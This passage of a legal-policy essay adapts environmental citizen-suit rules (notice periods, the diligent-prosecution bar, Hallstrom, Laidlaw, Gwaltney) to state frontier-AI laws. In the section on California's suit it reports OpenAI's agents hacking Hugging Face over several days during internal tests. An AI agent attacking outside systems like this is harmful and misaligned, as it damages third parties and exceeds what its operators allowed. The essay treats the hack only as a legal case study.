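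The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, calls the question of how much detail a notice letter needs "functional, fact-dependent, and case-specific." According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Interest Research Group NJ v. Hercules Inc*, a plaintiff doesn't have to describe every detail, and can later add monitoring and record-keeping violations directly related to a discharge that the letter identified. But Justia's *Shark River Cleanup Coalition v. Township of Wall* (2022) describes a suit that a nonprofit group lost because its letter gave the defendants too little information.

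### Hallstrom v. Tillamook County

The leading case on the notice period is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989). The Hallstroms owned a dairy farm next to a county landfill in Oregon. In April 1981 they notified the county that they intended to sue over the landfill under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal hazardous-waste statute. They sued a year later, after waiting about six times as long as the law required. But their lawyer had neglected to notify the EPA and the state, a requirement he later admitted he had known about.

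The county raised the mistake in March 1983, and the Hallstroms notified both agencies the next day, but neither was interested in taking action. The trial judge let the case continue, found in 1985 that the county had violated the act, and ordered it to remedy the violation. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that the judge should have dismissed the case.

The majority relied on the text, which provides that "no action may be commenced" until sixty days after notice, and concluded that pausing a case already filed does not meet this requirement. The justices sympathized with the complaint that dismissal would waste nearly four years of work, but they pointed out that the Hallstroms could still send the right letters and start again. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, argued that the statute required notice but did not specify the consequence of failing to give it. In his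 view, a sixty-day pause would have given the agencies and the county the same opportunity to act without discarding the trial.

*Hallstrom* interprets a federal statute, so it would not bind a California court interpreting a citizen-suit clause in SB 53. But a legislature that copied the federal wording would risk the same result. Legislators who agreed with Marshall could add a sentence telling judges to pause a premature case instead of dismissing it.

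### Does the wait achieve its purposes?

The U.S. Supreme Court identified two purposes for the rule. Notice lets the government take responsibility for enforcement, sometimes through an administrative order that makes a lawsuit unnecessary. It also gives the violator a chance to comply fully before anyone sues.

Jeffrey Miller, a former head of the EPA's enforcement program, argued in *Private Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws Part II* (1984) that sixty days' notice was too short for the government to prepare a case but long enough for the harm to happen. The EPA almost always needed more than sixty days to investigate a violation and refer it to the Justice Department, which then had sixty more days before it had to explain why it hadn't filed. Early Senate versions of the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision had required only thirty days' notice, but Congress doubled the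 period in conference to placate opponents who feared a flood of suits.

He had a higher opinion of the notice itself. Notices far outnumbered suits, which suggested to him that the notices were preventing unnecessary cases. Presumably some companies complied or settled, and some plaintiffs learned that they were wrong.

Miller was describing federal agencies more than forty years ago, and his criticism may apply less to a state AI law. California's attorney general can investigate a developer and sue it without referring the case to another department. But the office will have only a small team for SB 53, and deciding whether a developer followed its own framework could take that team a long time. Sixty days might be enough for the team to decide whether a complaint is serious, but would rarely be enough to prepare a lawsuit. The stronger reason for a notice period in an AI law is probably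 that developers would sometimes fix the problem.

### When plaintiffs can sue immediately

Congress let plaintiffs sue over some violations as soon as they send the notice letter. The Clean Water Act allows this for violations of toxic-pollutant standards and of the standards for newly built sources of pollution. The Clean Air Act allows it for violations of certain hazardous-pollutant rules and of orders issued by the EPA, and RCRA allows it for violations of its hazardous-waste rules.

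RCRA also requires a longer wait of ninety days after notice before a plaintiff can sue over waste that may present "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, unless the case also involves a breach of the hazardous-waste rules. Congress probably made the wait longest for these suits, despite the imminent danger, because they can succeed even if nobody has broken a specific rule, and it wanted the government to have more time to look at them.

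Most of these exceptions depend on which rule the violator broke, and Miller thought they made little sense. Breaking a toxic-pollutant standard often threatens nobody immediately, while a plaintiff who sees a real emergency coming may not fit any of the categories. He proposed letting plaintiffs sue without notice to stop something that would otherwise happen within the sixty-day waiting period, as long as they hadn't caused the urgency by delaying.

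The offshore drilling law comes closest to what he wanted. It lets a plaintiff sue immediately after giving notice if the violation is "an imminent threat to the public health or safety." The surface-mining law's *Citizens suits* section has a narrower version that requires a threat to the plaintiff's own health or safety. Congress also put it in the paragraph on suits against regulators, so it may not help someone suing a mine operator. The offshore wording would work better for AI, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon threatens the public at large, and a plaintiff could hardly prove that it threatened them in particular.

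A plaintiff who relies on an exception to the waiting period can lose the chance to sue. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Black Warrior Riverkeeper, Inc. v. Black Warrior Minerals, Inc.* (2013), environmentalists sued an Alabama coal mine eleven days after giving notice. They claimed the exception for newly built sources and left the mine's permit out of their complaint. The judges held that the permit already incorporated the new-source standards, so the plaintiffs had to sue over the permit and wait sixty days. They called the suit "a thinly veiled attempt to beat the State of Alabama to the courthouse." Alabama had meanwhile filed its own suit against the company, which prevented the environmentalists from suing again.

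Courts will not add an exception that the legislature left out. In *Hallstrom*, the plaintiffs and their supporters warned that violators could use the wait to finish what a citizen was trying to stop. They cited a Rhode Island case in which the Army Corps of Engineers had awarded a dredging contract before opponents could sue. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the danger but said it resulted from the balance Congress had struck. If an AI law copied the sixty-day wait but had no emergency exception, plaintiffs could not count on a judge to supply one.

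### The notice to xAI

The NAACP's case against xAI, a frontier AI company, is a recent example of the wait in practice. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), dated February 13, went to Elon Musk and other company representatives, the EPA, Mississippi's governor and the state's environmental agency. In it, the NAACP cited at least 27 unpermitted turbines in Southaven and offered to discuss a resolution during the notice period.

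Much of the evidence came from the company's own correspondence with the state agency, which the NAACP had obtained through public-records requests. Aerial photographs confirmed the number of turbines, and a thermal camera showed that at least nine of the eighteen then on site were running on October 31, 2025. This evidence made the letter very specific. An AI watchdog would struggle to write one as specific because it can't observe a company's safety tests from outside.

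Notifying the state was unlikely to achieve much. In July 2025 the Mississippi agency had told xAI that it agreed the turbines were exempt from permitting because they were mobile and temporary. Notice is required on the assumption that the government might want to enforce the law once it hears about a violation. The NAACP still had to wait, even though the state had already agreed with xAI that there was no violation.

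The NAACP sued on April 14, the sixtieth day. Its *Complaint* (2026) still listed 27 turbines. The following month, the plaintiffs' lawyers said in an Earthjustice press release, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, that xAI had added six more since the notice, for a total of 33. They estimated that the plant could emit 2,508 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, up from just over 1,700 in the complaint. The release doesn't give the dates of the additions, so xAI may have made them after the sixty days ended, but the notice did not persuade it to stop expanding.

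An earlier notice, which the NAACP sent xAI in June 2025 about unpermitted turbines at the company's first Memphis data center, may have had more effect. By the end of that summer, the site was powered by permitted turbines and the public utility. But a company affiliated with xAI had already applied for a permit in January, so the notice may only have sped up the change, if it had any effect.

### Sixty days after GPT-5.3-Codex

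OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and by February 10 the Midas Project had accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI responded that the framework required them only for models that could work independently for long periods.

Nolan reports that OpenAI had put this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. The company said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group supported its view that the model lacked that kind of autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the requirement didn't look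 ambiguous to him.

Now suppose SB 53 had contained a citizen-suit clause with the Clean Water Act's notice period. If the Midas Project had mailed its letters on February 10, it could have sued on April 11, 65 days after the release. The deadlines in the state AI laws are much shorter. If a developer had discovered a critical safety incident on February 10, and all three state laws had been in force, these dates would have applied:

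- February 11: tell an authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury (SB 53, 24 hours)
- February 13: report the incident in New York and Illinois (72 hours)
- February 25: report any other critical safety incident in California (15 days)
- April 11: earliest citizen suit, if someone had sent a notice on February 10 (60 days)

Comparing the sixty-day rule with the deadlines for reporting incidents is a little unfair to the sixty-day rule. A developer can report an incident in a few days because it only has to describe what happened, while an attorney general has to investigate and decide whether to sue. Still, the reporting deadlines suggest that legislators expected serious AI problems to develop over days. The sixty days also start only when an outsider sends a letter, which could be months after the violation.

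OpenAI could have used the waiting period to add the disputed safeguards, which is what the notice rule is meant to encourage. It could also have rewritten its framework, as SB 53 allows, to say that the safeguards applied only to autonomous models. An AI law could state that the version of the framework in force on the date of the alleged violation governs the suit, though whether the violation counts as finished would be a separate question.

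If OpenAI had released a successor to GPT-5.3-Codex before April 11, customers might have moved to it, and an order to add safeguards to the older model would have accomplished less. The watchdog might then have had to send a second notice about the new model and wait another sixty days. Miller saw the same problem in environmental cases, where a plaintiff may never get to court if every change in the facts requires a new notice. The *Hercules* approach of allowing closely related violations into the same suit would help, but violations involving a new model with different abilities and a different safety report may not be related closely enough.

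### Describing a violation from the outside

The Midas Project could have written a letter that met most of the requirements in 40 C.F.R. 135.3. Writing one about an incident that a developer had reported late would have been much harder.

| Required information | Release of GPT-5.3-Codex | Late incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Standard violated | The framework's passage on "high" cybersecurity risk | SB 53's 15-day deadline |
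| Activity | Releasing the model without the safeguards | Reporting after the deadline, if anyone outside knows |
| Who was responsible | OpenAI | The developer |
| Location | Means little for a model offered online | Means little |
| Dates | From February 5, 2026 | Depends on when the developer discovered the incident, which is confidential |

The regulation requires the sender to identify a violation but not to prove it. The Midas Project would have needed only to name the commitment and the release that appeared to break it, without knowing what safeguards OpenAI had built. This requirement is fairly easy to meet when the commitment is public. A group could also easily describe a missing transparency report or a framework that had disappeared from a website.

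A strict rule on specificity could make citizen suits almost impossible for commitments about what happens inside the company. A developer might promise monthly security reviews in its framework, and an outsider would have no way of knowing that it skipped the one in June. Legislators could let plaintiffs describe such a violation approximately, for instance by naming the promise and a three-month period. But that would make it easier to send speculative letters in the hope of learning something from the reply. Published audits like the ones Illinois will require would be a better solution, since they might supply enough detail for a notice.

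### Keeping security weaknesses out of the letter

A precise notice can create a security risk. Suppose a developer has promised to keep the weights of an unreleased model on isolated servers, and a watchdog learns that one copy is on an ordinary office network. A thief who read a letter specific enough to satisfy the regulation would know where to find that copy.

The Clean Water Act does not require the plaintiff to keep the notice letter secret. Earthjustice put the NAACP's letter on its website. Even if a plaintiff kept the letter private, someone might get it from a state agency through a public-records request, which is how the NAACP obtained xAI's correspondence. To prevent this, legislators would need to add citizen notices to the documents that SB 53 already exempts from such requests.

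One solution is a letter in two parts. The public part would name the developer, the duty and the approximate dates. A confidential attachment would describe the weakness and go only to the developer and the attorney general. California does something similar under Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. Private plaintiffs give sixty days' notice and send the facts supporting their claim to the attorney general in a separate attachment.

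Similarly, software security researchers often tell a company privately about a flaw and give it a fixed period, commonly ninety days, to fix it before they publish. Their experience is a reason to be careful about very short notice periods, because a lawsuit can draw attention to a weakness before the developer has repaired it. A judge could seal parts of the complaint, but journalists and competitors would still know there was something to find.

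Secrecy also weakens a watchdog's letter, which gets much of its force from publicity, and a developer could try to label every embarrassing detail a security risk. It would make sense to limit the attachment to information that could help someone cause harm, and to end the confidentiality once the developer has fixed the problem.

### Choosing a notice period

Thirty days seems a better default for an AI law than sixty, though sixty is the easiest period to defend by precedent. Early Senate drafts of the Clean Air Act's provision used thirty days, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given developers the same time to fix a minor first violation. Thirty days is long enough to publish a missing document or finish a short test. The law could give the attorney general one thirty-day extension if the office confirms in writing that it is investigating. Miller's criticism of the federal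 rule suggests that without an extension even sixty days would often be too short for the government.

An exception to the waiting period for imminent catastrophic risk is worth including, although plaintiffs could seldom use it. They would have to show that a disaster might be close, usually without access to the developer's tests. They would also need an injunction, since a penalty would not stop a release, but SB 53's enforcement clause does not offer injunctions. Even if a law did, a judge might require the plaintiff to post a bond before granting one early in the case, as judges can under the Clean Water Act. The offshore-drilling law ties the bond to the losses that the injunction might cause, and the losses from delaying a frontier model could exceed a watchdog group's entire budget.

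None of the camps in this debate appears to have published a view on notice periods for AI suits, so their likely choices can only be inferred. People who want only the attorney general to enforce the law would not need a notice period. They might accept a formal complaint that the office had to answer, with no right to sue afterward. If the law allowed private suits anyway, they would probably want a notice period of sixty or ninety days with no emergency exception, to give the state as much control as possible.

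People who want to copy the environmental rules would keep the sixty-day wait, because lawyers and judges already know how it works, and would probably borrow the offshore law's exception for imminent threats. People who want to adapt the rules would be more likely to choose a thirty-day wait, the same kind of exception and a confidential attachment, because they mainly worry that violations will be over before anyone can sue.

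Advocates of damages suits have little reason to want a waiting period, because fixing a model within sixty days does not compensate someone it has already hurt. The surface-mining law reflects this. It requires notice before suits that enforce the law, but a separate provision lets injured people sue a mine operator for damages without a waiting period.

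## When government action blocks a private suit

The government can file its own case during the notice period, before the private plaintiff is allowed to sue. The diligent-prosecution bar may then prevent the private suit, as it did for the environmentalists in *Black Warrior Riverkeeper* after Alabama sued the coal mine. *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks*, an alert to companies from the law firm Frantz Ward, lists the bar among the defenses that often decide a case before the parties exchange evidence.

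Section 505 of the Clean Water Act forbids a citizen suit if the EPA or a state "has commenced and is diligently prosecuting a civil or criminal action" in a federal or state court "to require compliance with the standard, limitation, or order" at issue. The government must have filed its case in court first, must be pursuing it diligently, and must be enforcing the same rule that the private plaintiff wants to enforce. Lawyers have disputed almost every part of that clause.

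### Getting to court first

The bar stops a citizen from starting a suit but not from continuing one already under way. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation v. American Recovery* (1985), the EPA sued shortly after an environmental group did, and the Fourth Circuit let the group's suit continue.

A plaintiff who sues before the government does can still lose the case to a later settlement, because courts generally don't let anyone relitigate a settled claim. In *Friends of Milwaukee's Rivers* (2004), private groups sued Milwaukee's sewerage district over sewage overflows, and Wisconsin then filed its own suit and settled at once. The Seventh Circuit ruled that the state's settlement could end the private suit only if the state had been diligent, and that a judge had to examine whether the settlement was likely to stop the overflows. The trial judge later decided that it was likely to, and the private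 groups lost.

### Penalties imposed outside court

Agencies do much of their enforcement through letters, orders and administrative penalties, without going to court, but Section 505 mentions only courts. In *Baughman v. Bradford Coal* (1979), the Third Circuit considered whether a Pennsylvania environmental board could count as a court under the Clean Air Act's similar wording. It accepted that some boards might, but ruled that this one did not because it could not issue injunctions and citizens had no right to join its cases.

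Congress added a second bar in 1987, when it gave the EPA the power to impose Clean Water Act penalties itself. Under 33 U.S.C. 1319(g)(6), a citizen cannot bring a "civil penalty action" over a violation if the EPA is diligently pursuing an administrative penalty for it, if a state is doing so under a comparable state law, or if the violator has already paid a penalty under a final order. The bar does not apply to a plaintiff who gave notice before the agency began its action and who sues within 120 days of that notice, so a polluter cannot block such a suit by responding to the notice with a request to a friendly agency for a small fine.

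For three decades, until *Blackstone Headwaters Coalition v. Gallo Builders* (2022), the First Circuit read this second bar as covering injunctions too. In that case, Massachusetts regulators had issued an order against the builders of a Worcester housing development over muddy runoff, then settled with them. When a river group sued over the same runoff, the full court held that the settlement could block the group's claim for penalties but not its request for an injunction, because Congress had written "civil penalty action" and not "action." The Eighth Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Arkansas Wildlife Federation v. ICI Americas* (1994), reasoning that private injunctions would interfere with a state's chosen remedy just as much as private penalties would.

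In *Naturaland Trust v. Dakota Finance* (2022), the Fourth Circuit considered when an agency action begins. South Carolina's environmental agency had sent a farm's owners a notice of alleged violation and invited them to a voluntary, informal conference that was closed to the public. The court held that sending the notice did not commence an action, and so did not block a citizen suit.

Lawyers and appeals courts still disagree about whether administrative enforcement can block a private suit. In an alert, the law firm Frantz Ward says only that the bar "may also apply in certain administrative enforcement contexts." It cites a recent case, *Clean Water and Air Legacy v. Tofte Wastewater Treatment Association*, and an older one about an oil company, but does not describe either ruling.

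In an AI law, the second bar would matter more in New York than in California. California gave no agency the power to fine developers under SB 53. New York's new office can fine a developer for a missing ownership statement, but not for breaching its own framework. If New York later let the office penalize such breaches, legislators would have to decide whether a small administrative fine should end a watchdog's claim for an injunction. *Gallo Builders* offers the better rule, because paying a fine doesn't strengthen a model's safeguards.

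### How hard the government has to try

Judges usually presume that the government is being diligent. In *Piney Run Preservation Association v. County Commissioners* (2008), neighbors complained that a Maryland sewage plant was discharging water too warm for a trout stream. The state had negotiated a court settlement with the county. The Fourth Circuit asked whether the state's case could produce compliance and whether the state had designed it in good faith to do so. A plaintiff can't defeat the presumption by showing that the state was less aggressive than the plaintiff wanted or that the result was imperfect.

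The protection can last for years after the parties settle. In *Group Against Smog and Pollution v. Shenango* (2016), a Clean Air Act case about a coke plant near Pittsburgh, the Third Circuit held that the government can still be diligently prosecuting a case after a judge enters a final settlement order, because officials still monitor and enforce it. A frontier developer that agreed to a five-year order might get five years of protection against private suits over the same matter. That's reasonable if the attorney general checks compliance, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether anyone was checking.

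Judges would probably defer more to the government in an AI case. They can compare a zinc reading with a permit limit themselves and notice when a state has asked for too little, but few could tell whether a settlement requiring "enhanced monitoring" of a model being tested was demanding or trivial.

### Laidlaw's lawsuit against itself

The best-known example of a government suit that was not diligent enough to block a private one comes from the litigation behind *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a Supreme Court decision now cited mainly for its rulings on penalties and standing. Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and repeatedly put more mercury into the North Tyger River than its permit allowed. On April 10, 1992, Friends of the Earth and a local group gave notice that they would sue in sixty days.

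Laidlaw's lawyer then asked the state's environmental agency whether it would consider suing his client. The trial judge later found that the company did this to block the citizen suit. The agency agreed to sue, and the company's lawyer drafted the complaint and paid the filing fee. On June 9, the last day before the notice period ended, the two sides settled. Laidlaw agreed to pay $100,000 and make "every effort" to comply with its permit.

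The environmental groups sued anyway, three days later. The trial judge ruled that the state had not diligently prosecuted its case. He noted that Laidlaw had helped prepare both the complaint and the settlement, and that the agreement was reached with "unusual haste", which left the groups no chance to intervene. He also found that the state had not recovered, or even calculated, what Laidlaw had saved by breaking its permit. He later put that saving at about $1.1 million, roughly eleven times the penalty.

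The exception that keeps administrative fines from blocking early plaintiffs' suits could not have helped the groups here, because the company had arranged a case in court and section 505 has no matching exception for court cases. Their suit survived only because the judge examined how that case came about and the company had left unusually clear evidence. If Laidlaw had let the state write its own complaint and agreed to a somewhat larger penalty, the presumption of diligence might well have protected it.

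### Which rule the government is enforcing

A government case blocks a private suit only if it seeks compliance with the same standard. The most useful precedent for AI is *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance v. Chico Scrap Metal* (2013). California county prosecutors had brought criminal and civil cases against a scrap-metal company over hazardous waste at its sites. A fishing group then sued over polluted rainwater running off the same sites. The company argued that the prosecutors' cases blocked the suit, but the Ninth Circuit let it proceed because the prosecutors had not been trying to enforce the stormwater permit.

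### What the private plaintiff keeps

Section 505 lets a citizen who is barred from suing join the government's case, but only in federal court. EPA rules partly fill this gap. States that run the permit program must either let affected citizens intervene or promise several lesser protections, including thirty days for public comment on a proposed settlement. The US Justice Department also takes comments for at least thirty days before asking a judge to approve a settlement of a pollution case.

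Laidlaw's arrangement suggests why these rights matter. With a thirty-day comment period, the parties could not have agreed on a deal and finished the case within a day. But intervening costs money, and an intervenor who thinks a settlement is weak can usually only try to persuade the judge to reject it.

### California's investigation and suit

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve its records and demanding that it stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. The attorneys general of California and New York did not sign.

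California disclosed its own investigation about two months before suing OpenAI, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also mentioned that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

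California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. His office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

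OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out his company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the hack.

Boone and Barmann both describe the unfair-competition and public-nuisance claims without mentioning SB 53. A prosecutor could still rely on SB 53 without citing it in the caption, by using a breach of its adherence duty as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair-competition claim. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies might support that theory, though those policies are not necessarily part of its published framework.

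### Would it block a citizen suit?

Suppose SB 53 had contained a clause copied from section 505, and a watchdog tried to sue OpenAI on November 17 for failing to follow its framework during the tests that led to the hack. No court has decided such a case, so the answers below rely on analogy.

| Government action in 2026 | Would it block the watchdog's suit? |
|---|---|
| Letter from fifteen attorneys general, August 3 | No, because a letter is not a court case |
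| California's investigation and September subpoena | No, for the same reason |
| Suits by eight other states over ChatGPT, October 14 | No, because they concern different conduct and other states' laws |
| California's suit, November 16 | Only if it seeks compliance with the adherence duty |

The subpoena is the easiest case because it only asks for information. In *Naturaland*, the agency went further and formally accused the farm's owners of a violation, and the Fourth Circuit still found that no action had commenced. Even if Bonta had asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, the judge would have been deciding whether OpenAI had to hand over documents, not whether it had to follow its framework.

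California's November suit easily meets most of the requirements. The state filed it in court a day before the imaginary watchdog filed its own. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the investigation, so the suit isn't plausibly comparable to Laidlaw's arrangement. The main dispute would be whether the state was enforcing the same standard as the watchdog. If the state's unfair-competition claim rests on the adherence duty, the watchdog would probably be blocked. If it rests only on misleading statements and unsafe testing, *Chico Scrap Metal* suggests that the watchdog could proceed, even though both cases would concern the same hack.

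Under that second result, OpenAI would have to defend the same conduct twice, even though an order forcing it to test models more safely might cover everything the watchdog wanted. The attorney general could instead sue under SB 53's own enforcement clause alone, but that clause offers only a penalty, so a watchdog could argue that he was not acting "to require compliance." A judge might reply that a fine pushes a company to comply, but section 505 is worded for a government that can get an injunction under the statute it is enforcing.

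The watchdog could also have sued before the state did. If it had mailed a notice on July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the sixty days would have ended on Sunday, September 20. It could have filed the next day, eight weeks before the state, and the bar would not have applied. Bonta filed 118 days after the announcement, which is quick for a contested case against a company that was allegedly withholding evidence. Sixty days would have been too short for him, as one would expect from Miller's criticism of the federal rule.

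### Another state's law

California's suit would probably not block a citizen suit under New York's RAISE Act, if New York ever allowed one. The July hack came too early for the act to apply. Even for later conduct, California would be enforcing its own laws, and a New York clause copied from section 505 would block a citizen suit only when a government case sought compliance with New York's standard.

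Section 505's wording could cause trouble because it refers to an action by a "State" without specifying which one. This is usually harmless for a pipe, which sits in one state and has one permit. But a frontier developer is likely to publish a single framework to satisfy California, New York and Illinois, so it could argue that any state enforcing that framework is enforcing the same standard. If judges agreed, a developer facing a citizen suit in New York could settle with a friendlier attorney general elsewhere to block the suit. New York could prevent this by letting only its own attorney general's case block a private suit.

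On October 14, states filed eight separate suits against OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers. If a law let any pending government case against a developer block private enforcement, there might always be a case blocking it.

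### Control and token prosecutions

Supporters of the bar in environmental law argue that it keeps elected officials in charge. The Supreme Court gave an example in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). Suppose the EPA agrees not to seek penalties if a company installs expensive equipment that the law doesn't require. If a citizen could later sue for the penalties, the company would have had little reason to agree. An attorney general might want to make a similar bargain with an AI developer, such as giving up a $1 million penalty in exchange for independent monitoring of every future test.

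Critics reply that a bar on private suits invites token prosecutions. *Laidlaw* proves that this can happen, but not how often. The trial judge in that case refused to apply the bar, so the diligence requirement worked, though only after a long fight over the state's motives.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the rule gives governments control mainly when they can file quickly. A contested case takes months to prepare, but a friendly one can be ready in weeks because the defendant supplies the facts. In *Laidlaw*, the defendant even wrote South Carolina's case, and the state filed it before the sixty-day deadline. California would have missed the same deadline with a case the defendant was resisting. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the reason for the difference would apply to most lawsuits, so the deadline favors the government cases that least deserve to block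 a private suit.

Token prosecutions would also be harder to recognize under SB 53. In *Laidlaw* the judge could compare the penalty with what the company had saved. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, and a developer that skipped a month of testing to beat a competitor might gain far more than that, so even the maximum could look like a token penalty. A judge would instead have to ask whether the state's case had made the developer do the testing.

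California has no rule blocking private suits when the government acts, and both the state and private groups have now sued. On November 12, four days before the state sued, four nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm from their technology. The plaintiffs ask for an injunction, which makes this the closest thing so far to a citizen suit over frontier AI safety, though the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

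The unfair-competition law has no notice period and no diligent-prosecution bar, so OpenAI now faces a public case and a private one in the same court, and both refer to the July hack. The private case isn't redundant, because California sued only OpenAI, while the nonprofits sued five developers. But unless the court coordinates the cases, two judges could give OpenAI different instructions about how to test its models. Even opponents of the diligent-prosecution bar in environmental law would probably want a way to prevent that.

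### Drafting a version for AI

A legislature adapting the bar would have to define what counts as the same violation. California's Proposition 65 blocks a private suit when a public prosecutor is diligently pursuing "an action against the violation," which is narrower in one way than section 505's reference to "the standard." If the attorney general sued over the July hack as a breach of the adherence duty, a developer could argue under section 505 that the whole duty was one standard. The state's case would then also block a claim about the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan described. Proposition 65's wording would more clearly separate the two claims.

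It would still leave doubt about cases under other statutes. The best solution is probably to block a private claim when the attorney general is suing over the same conduct and seeking a remedy that would correct it, whichever law the state uses. OpenAI would then not have to defend its July tests twice. But an attorney general could block a strong private claim by adding a vague paragraph to an unrelated case, so the clause should require the state's complaint to identify the conduct.

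A government investigation alone should not block a private suit, since it can continue for years without a result and the public may never learn how it ended. But it might justify a delay. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue employers for labor-law penalties, gives the state a limited period to investigate before the worker can go to court. A single thirty-day extension would work for ordinary AI violations, but it would not have given California Attorney General Rob Bonta enough time, and a four-month wait would be too long when a model is about to be released.

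A takeover rule would deal with this better than a longer wait. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private party who accuses a company of defrauding the government files first, and the government then has at least sixty days to decide whether to take charge of the case. An AI law could let the attorney general take over a citizen suit at any point before trial, with the private plaintiff remaining as a party. The state could then move slowly without losing its chance to lead the case, and developers would have no reason to arrange a hasty friendly suit. Legislators would need to decide whether the attorney general could also drop the case after taking over. In the NAACP's suit against xAI, the US Justice Department has asked to end a citizen suit without prosecuting anyone. Reinoehl calls this a misapplication of the bar in *Trump’s DOJ Attempts to Erode Another Pillar of Citizens’ Involvement*.

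Settlements need their own rule, because one was central to *Laidlaw*. The attorney general could publish a proposed settlement for thirty days, with security details removed, and disclose whether the developer had helped write the complaint. The judge could then protect the developer from private suits only after finding that the settlement would end the violation, and only for as long as the developer complied with it. Neither a promise to make "every effort" to comply nor a fine that left the promised safeguards unbuilt would meet that test.

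## Suing over violations that have ended

A company that gets a notice letter can often avoid the suit by ending its violation before the plaintiff files, even if the government takes no action. Under the Clean Water Act, private parties cannot sue over a wholly past violation, meaning one that is over and unlikely to recur. The Supreme Court announced that rule in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), and the lower courts took two more years to apply it to the company in that case.

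### The meatpacking plant

Gwaltney of Smithfield slaughtered hogs and packed pork in Virginia, and released treated wastewater into the Pagan River, which drains toward Chesapeake Bay. Its permit limited several pollutants. The lawsuit was mainly about nitrogen, which feeds algae whose decay uses up a river's oxygen, and chlorine, which the plant needed to kill bacteria but is toxic to river life in excess.

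According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance*, Gwaltney's plant violated its permit at least 237 times between January 1979 and June 1984. Gwaltney accepted responsibility for more than 150 of those violations, which happened after it bought the business in October 1981. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council found the violations in the company's own monitoring reports and gave notice on February 29, 1984. The plant violated its permit thirteen more times before they sued on June 15. The last recorded violation was on May 15, a month before the suit.

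The sixty-day notice period had ended in late April. If the groups had sued promptly, the May 15 violation would have come after their complaint, and the company could hardly have claimed that its violations were over.

At first, the company argued that the groups had sued too early, because Virginia was about to bring its own case. In May 1985, after the trial and a winter without problems, it asked the judge to dismiss the suit on a new ground, that it had been complying when the groups filed. The judge refused and imposed a penalty of $1,285,322, of which $995,500 was for chlorine and $289,822 for nitrogen. Ann Powers (1999), in *Gwaltney of Smithfield Revisited*, calls it the largest penalty in any citizen suit up to then. Powers was the foundation's general counsel during the case, so she is not a neutral source on whether the Supreme Court decided it correctly.

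### What "to be in violation" means

The Fourth Circuit upheld the penalty in 1986, ruling that citizens could sue over past violations. The Fifth Circuit had recently ruled the other way in *Hamker v. Diamond Shamrock*, a case about a single leak from an oil pipeline. The Supreme Court took *Gwaltney* to settle the question.

Section 505 lets a citizen sue a person alleged "to be in violation." Justice Marshall, writing for the majority, read those words to require a continuous or intermittent violation, which he defined as "a reasonable likelihood that a past polluter will continue to pollute in the future." He pointed out that Congress used the present tense throughout the section, while the provision on government penalties covers anyone "who violates" the act. The committee reports also described citizen suits as a way to stop pollution.

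His second argument was that if the notice rule exists to let a company avoid a suit by complying, notice would serve no purpose once the violation had ended. His third was that Congress meant citizens to supplement government enforcement, and that suits over past violations could disrupt the government's agreements with polluters.

Miller (1988), the former EPA official who also criticized the sixty-day wait, rejected all of this in *Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd. v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc*. He wrote that Congress had copied section 505 almost word for word from the Clean Air Act, at a time when private plaintiffs under that act could get only injunctions. The drafters had used the present tense because nobody needs an injunction against something that has stopped. When Congress added penalties to the Clean Water Act, it probably didn't think about the tense.

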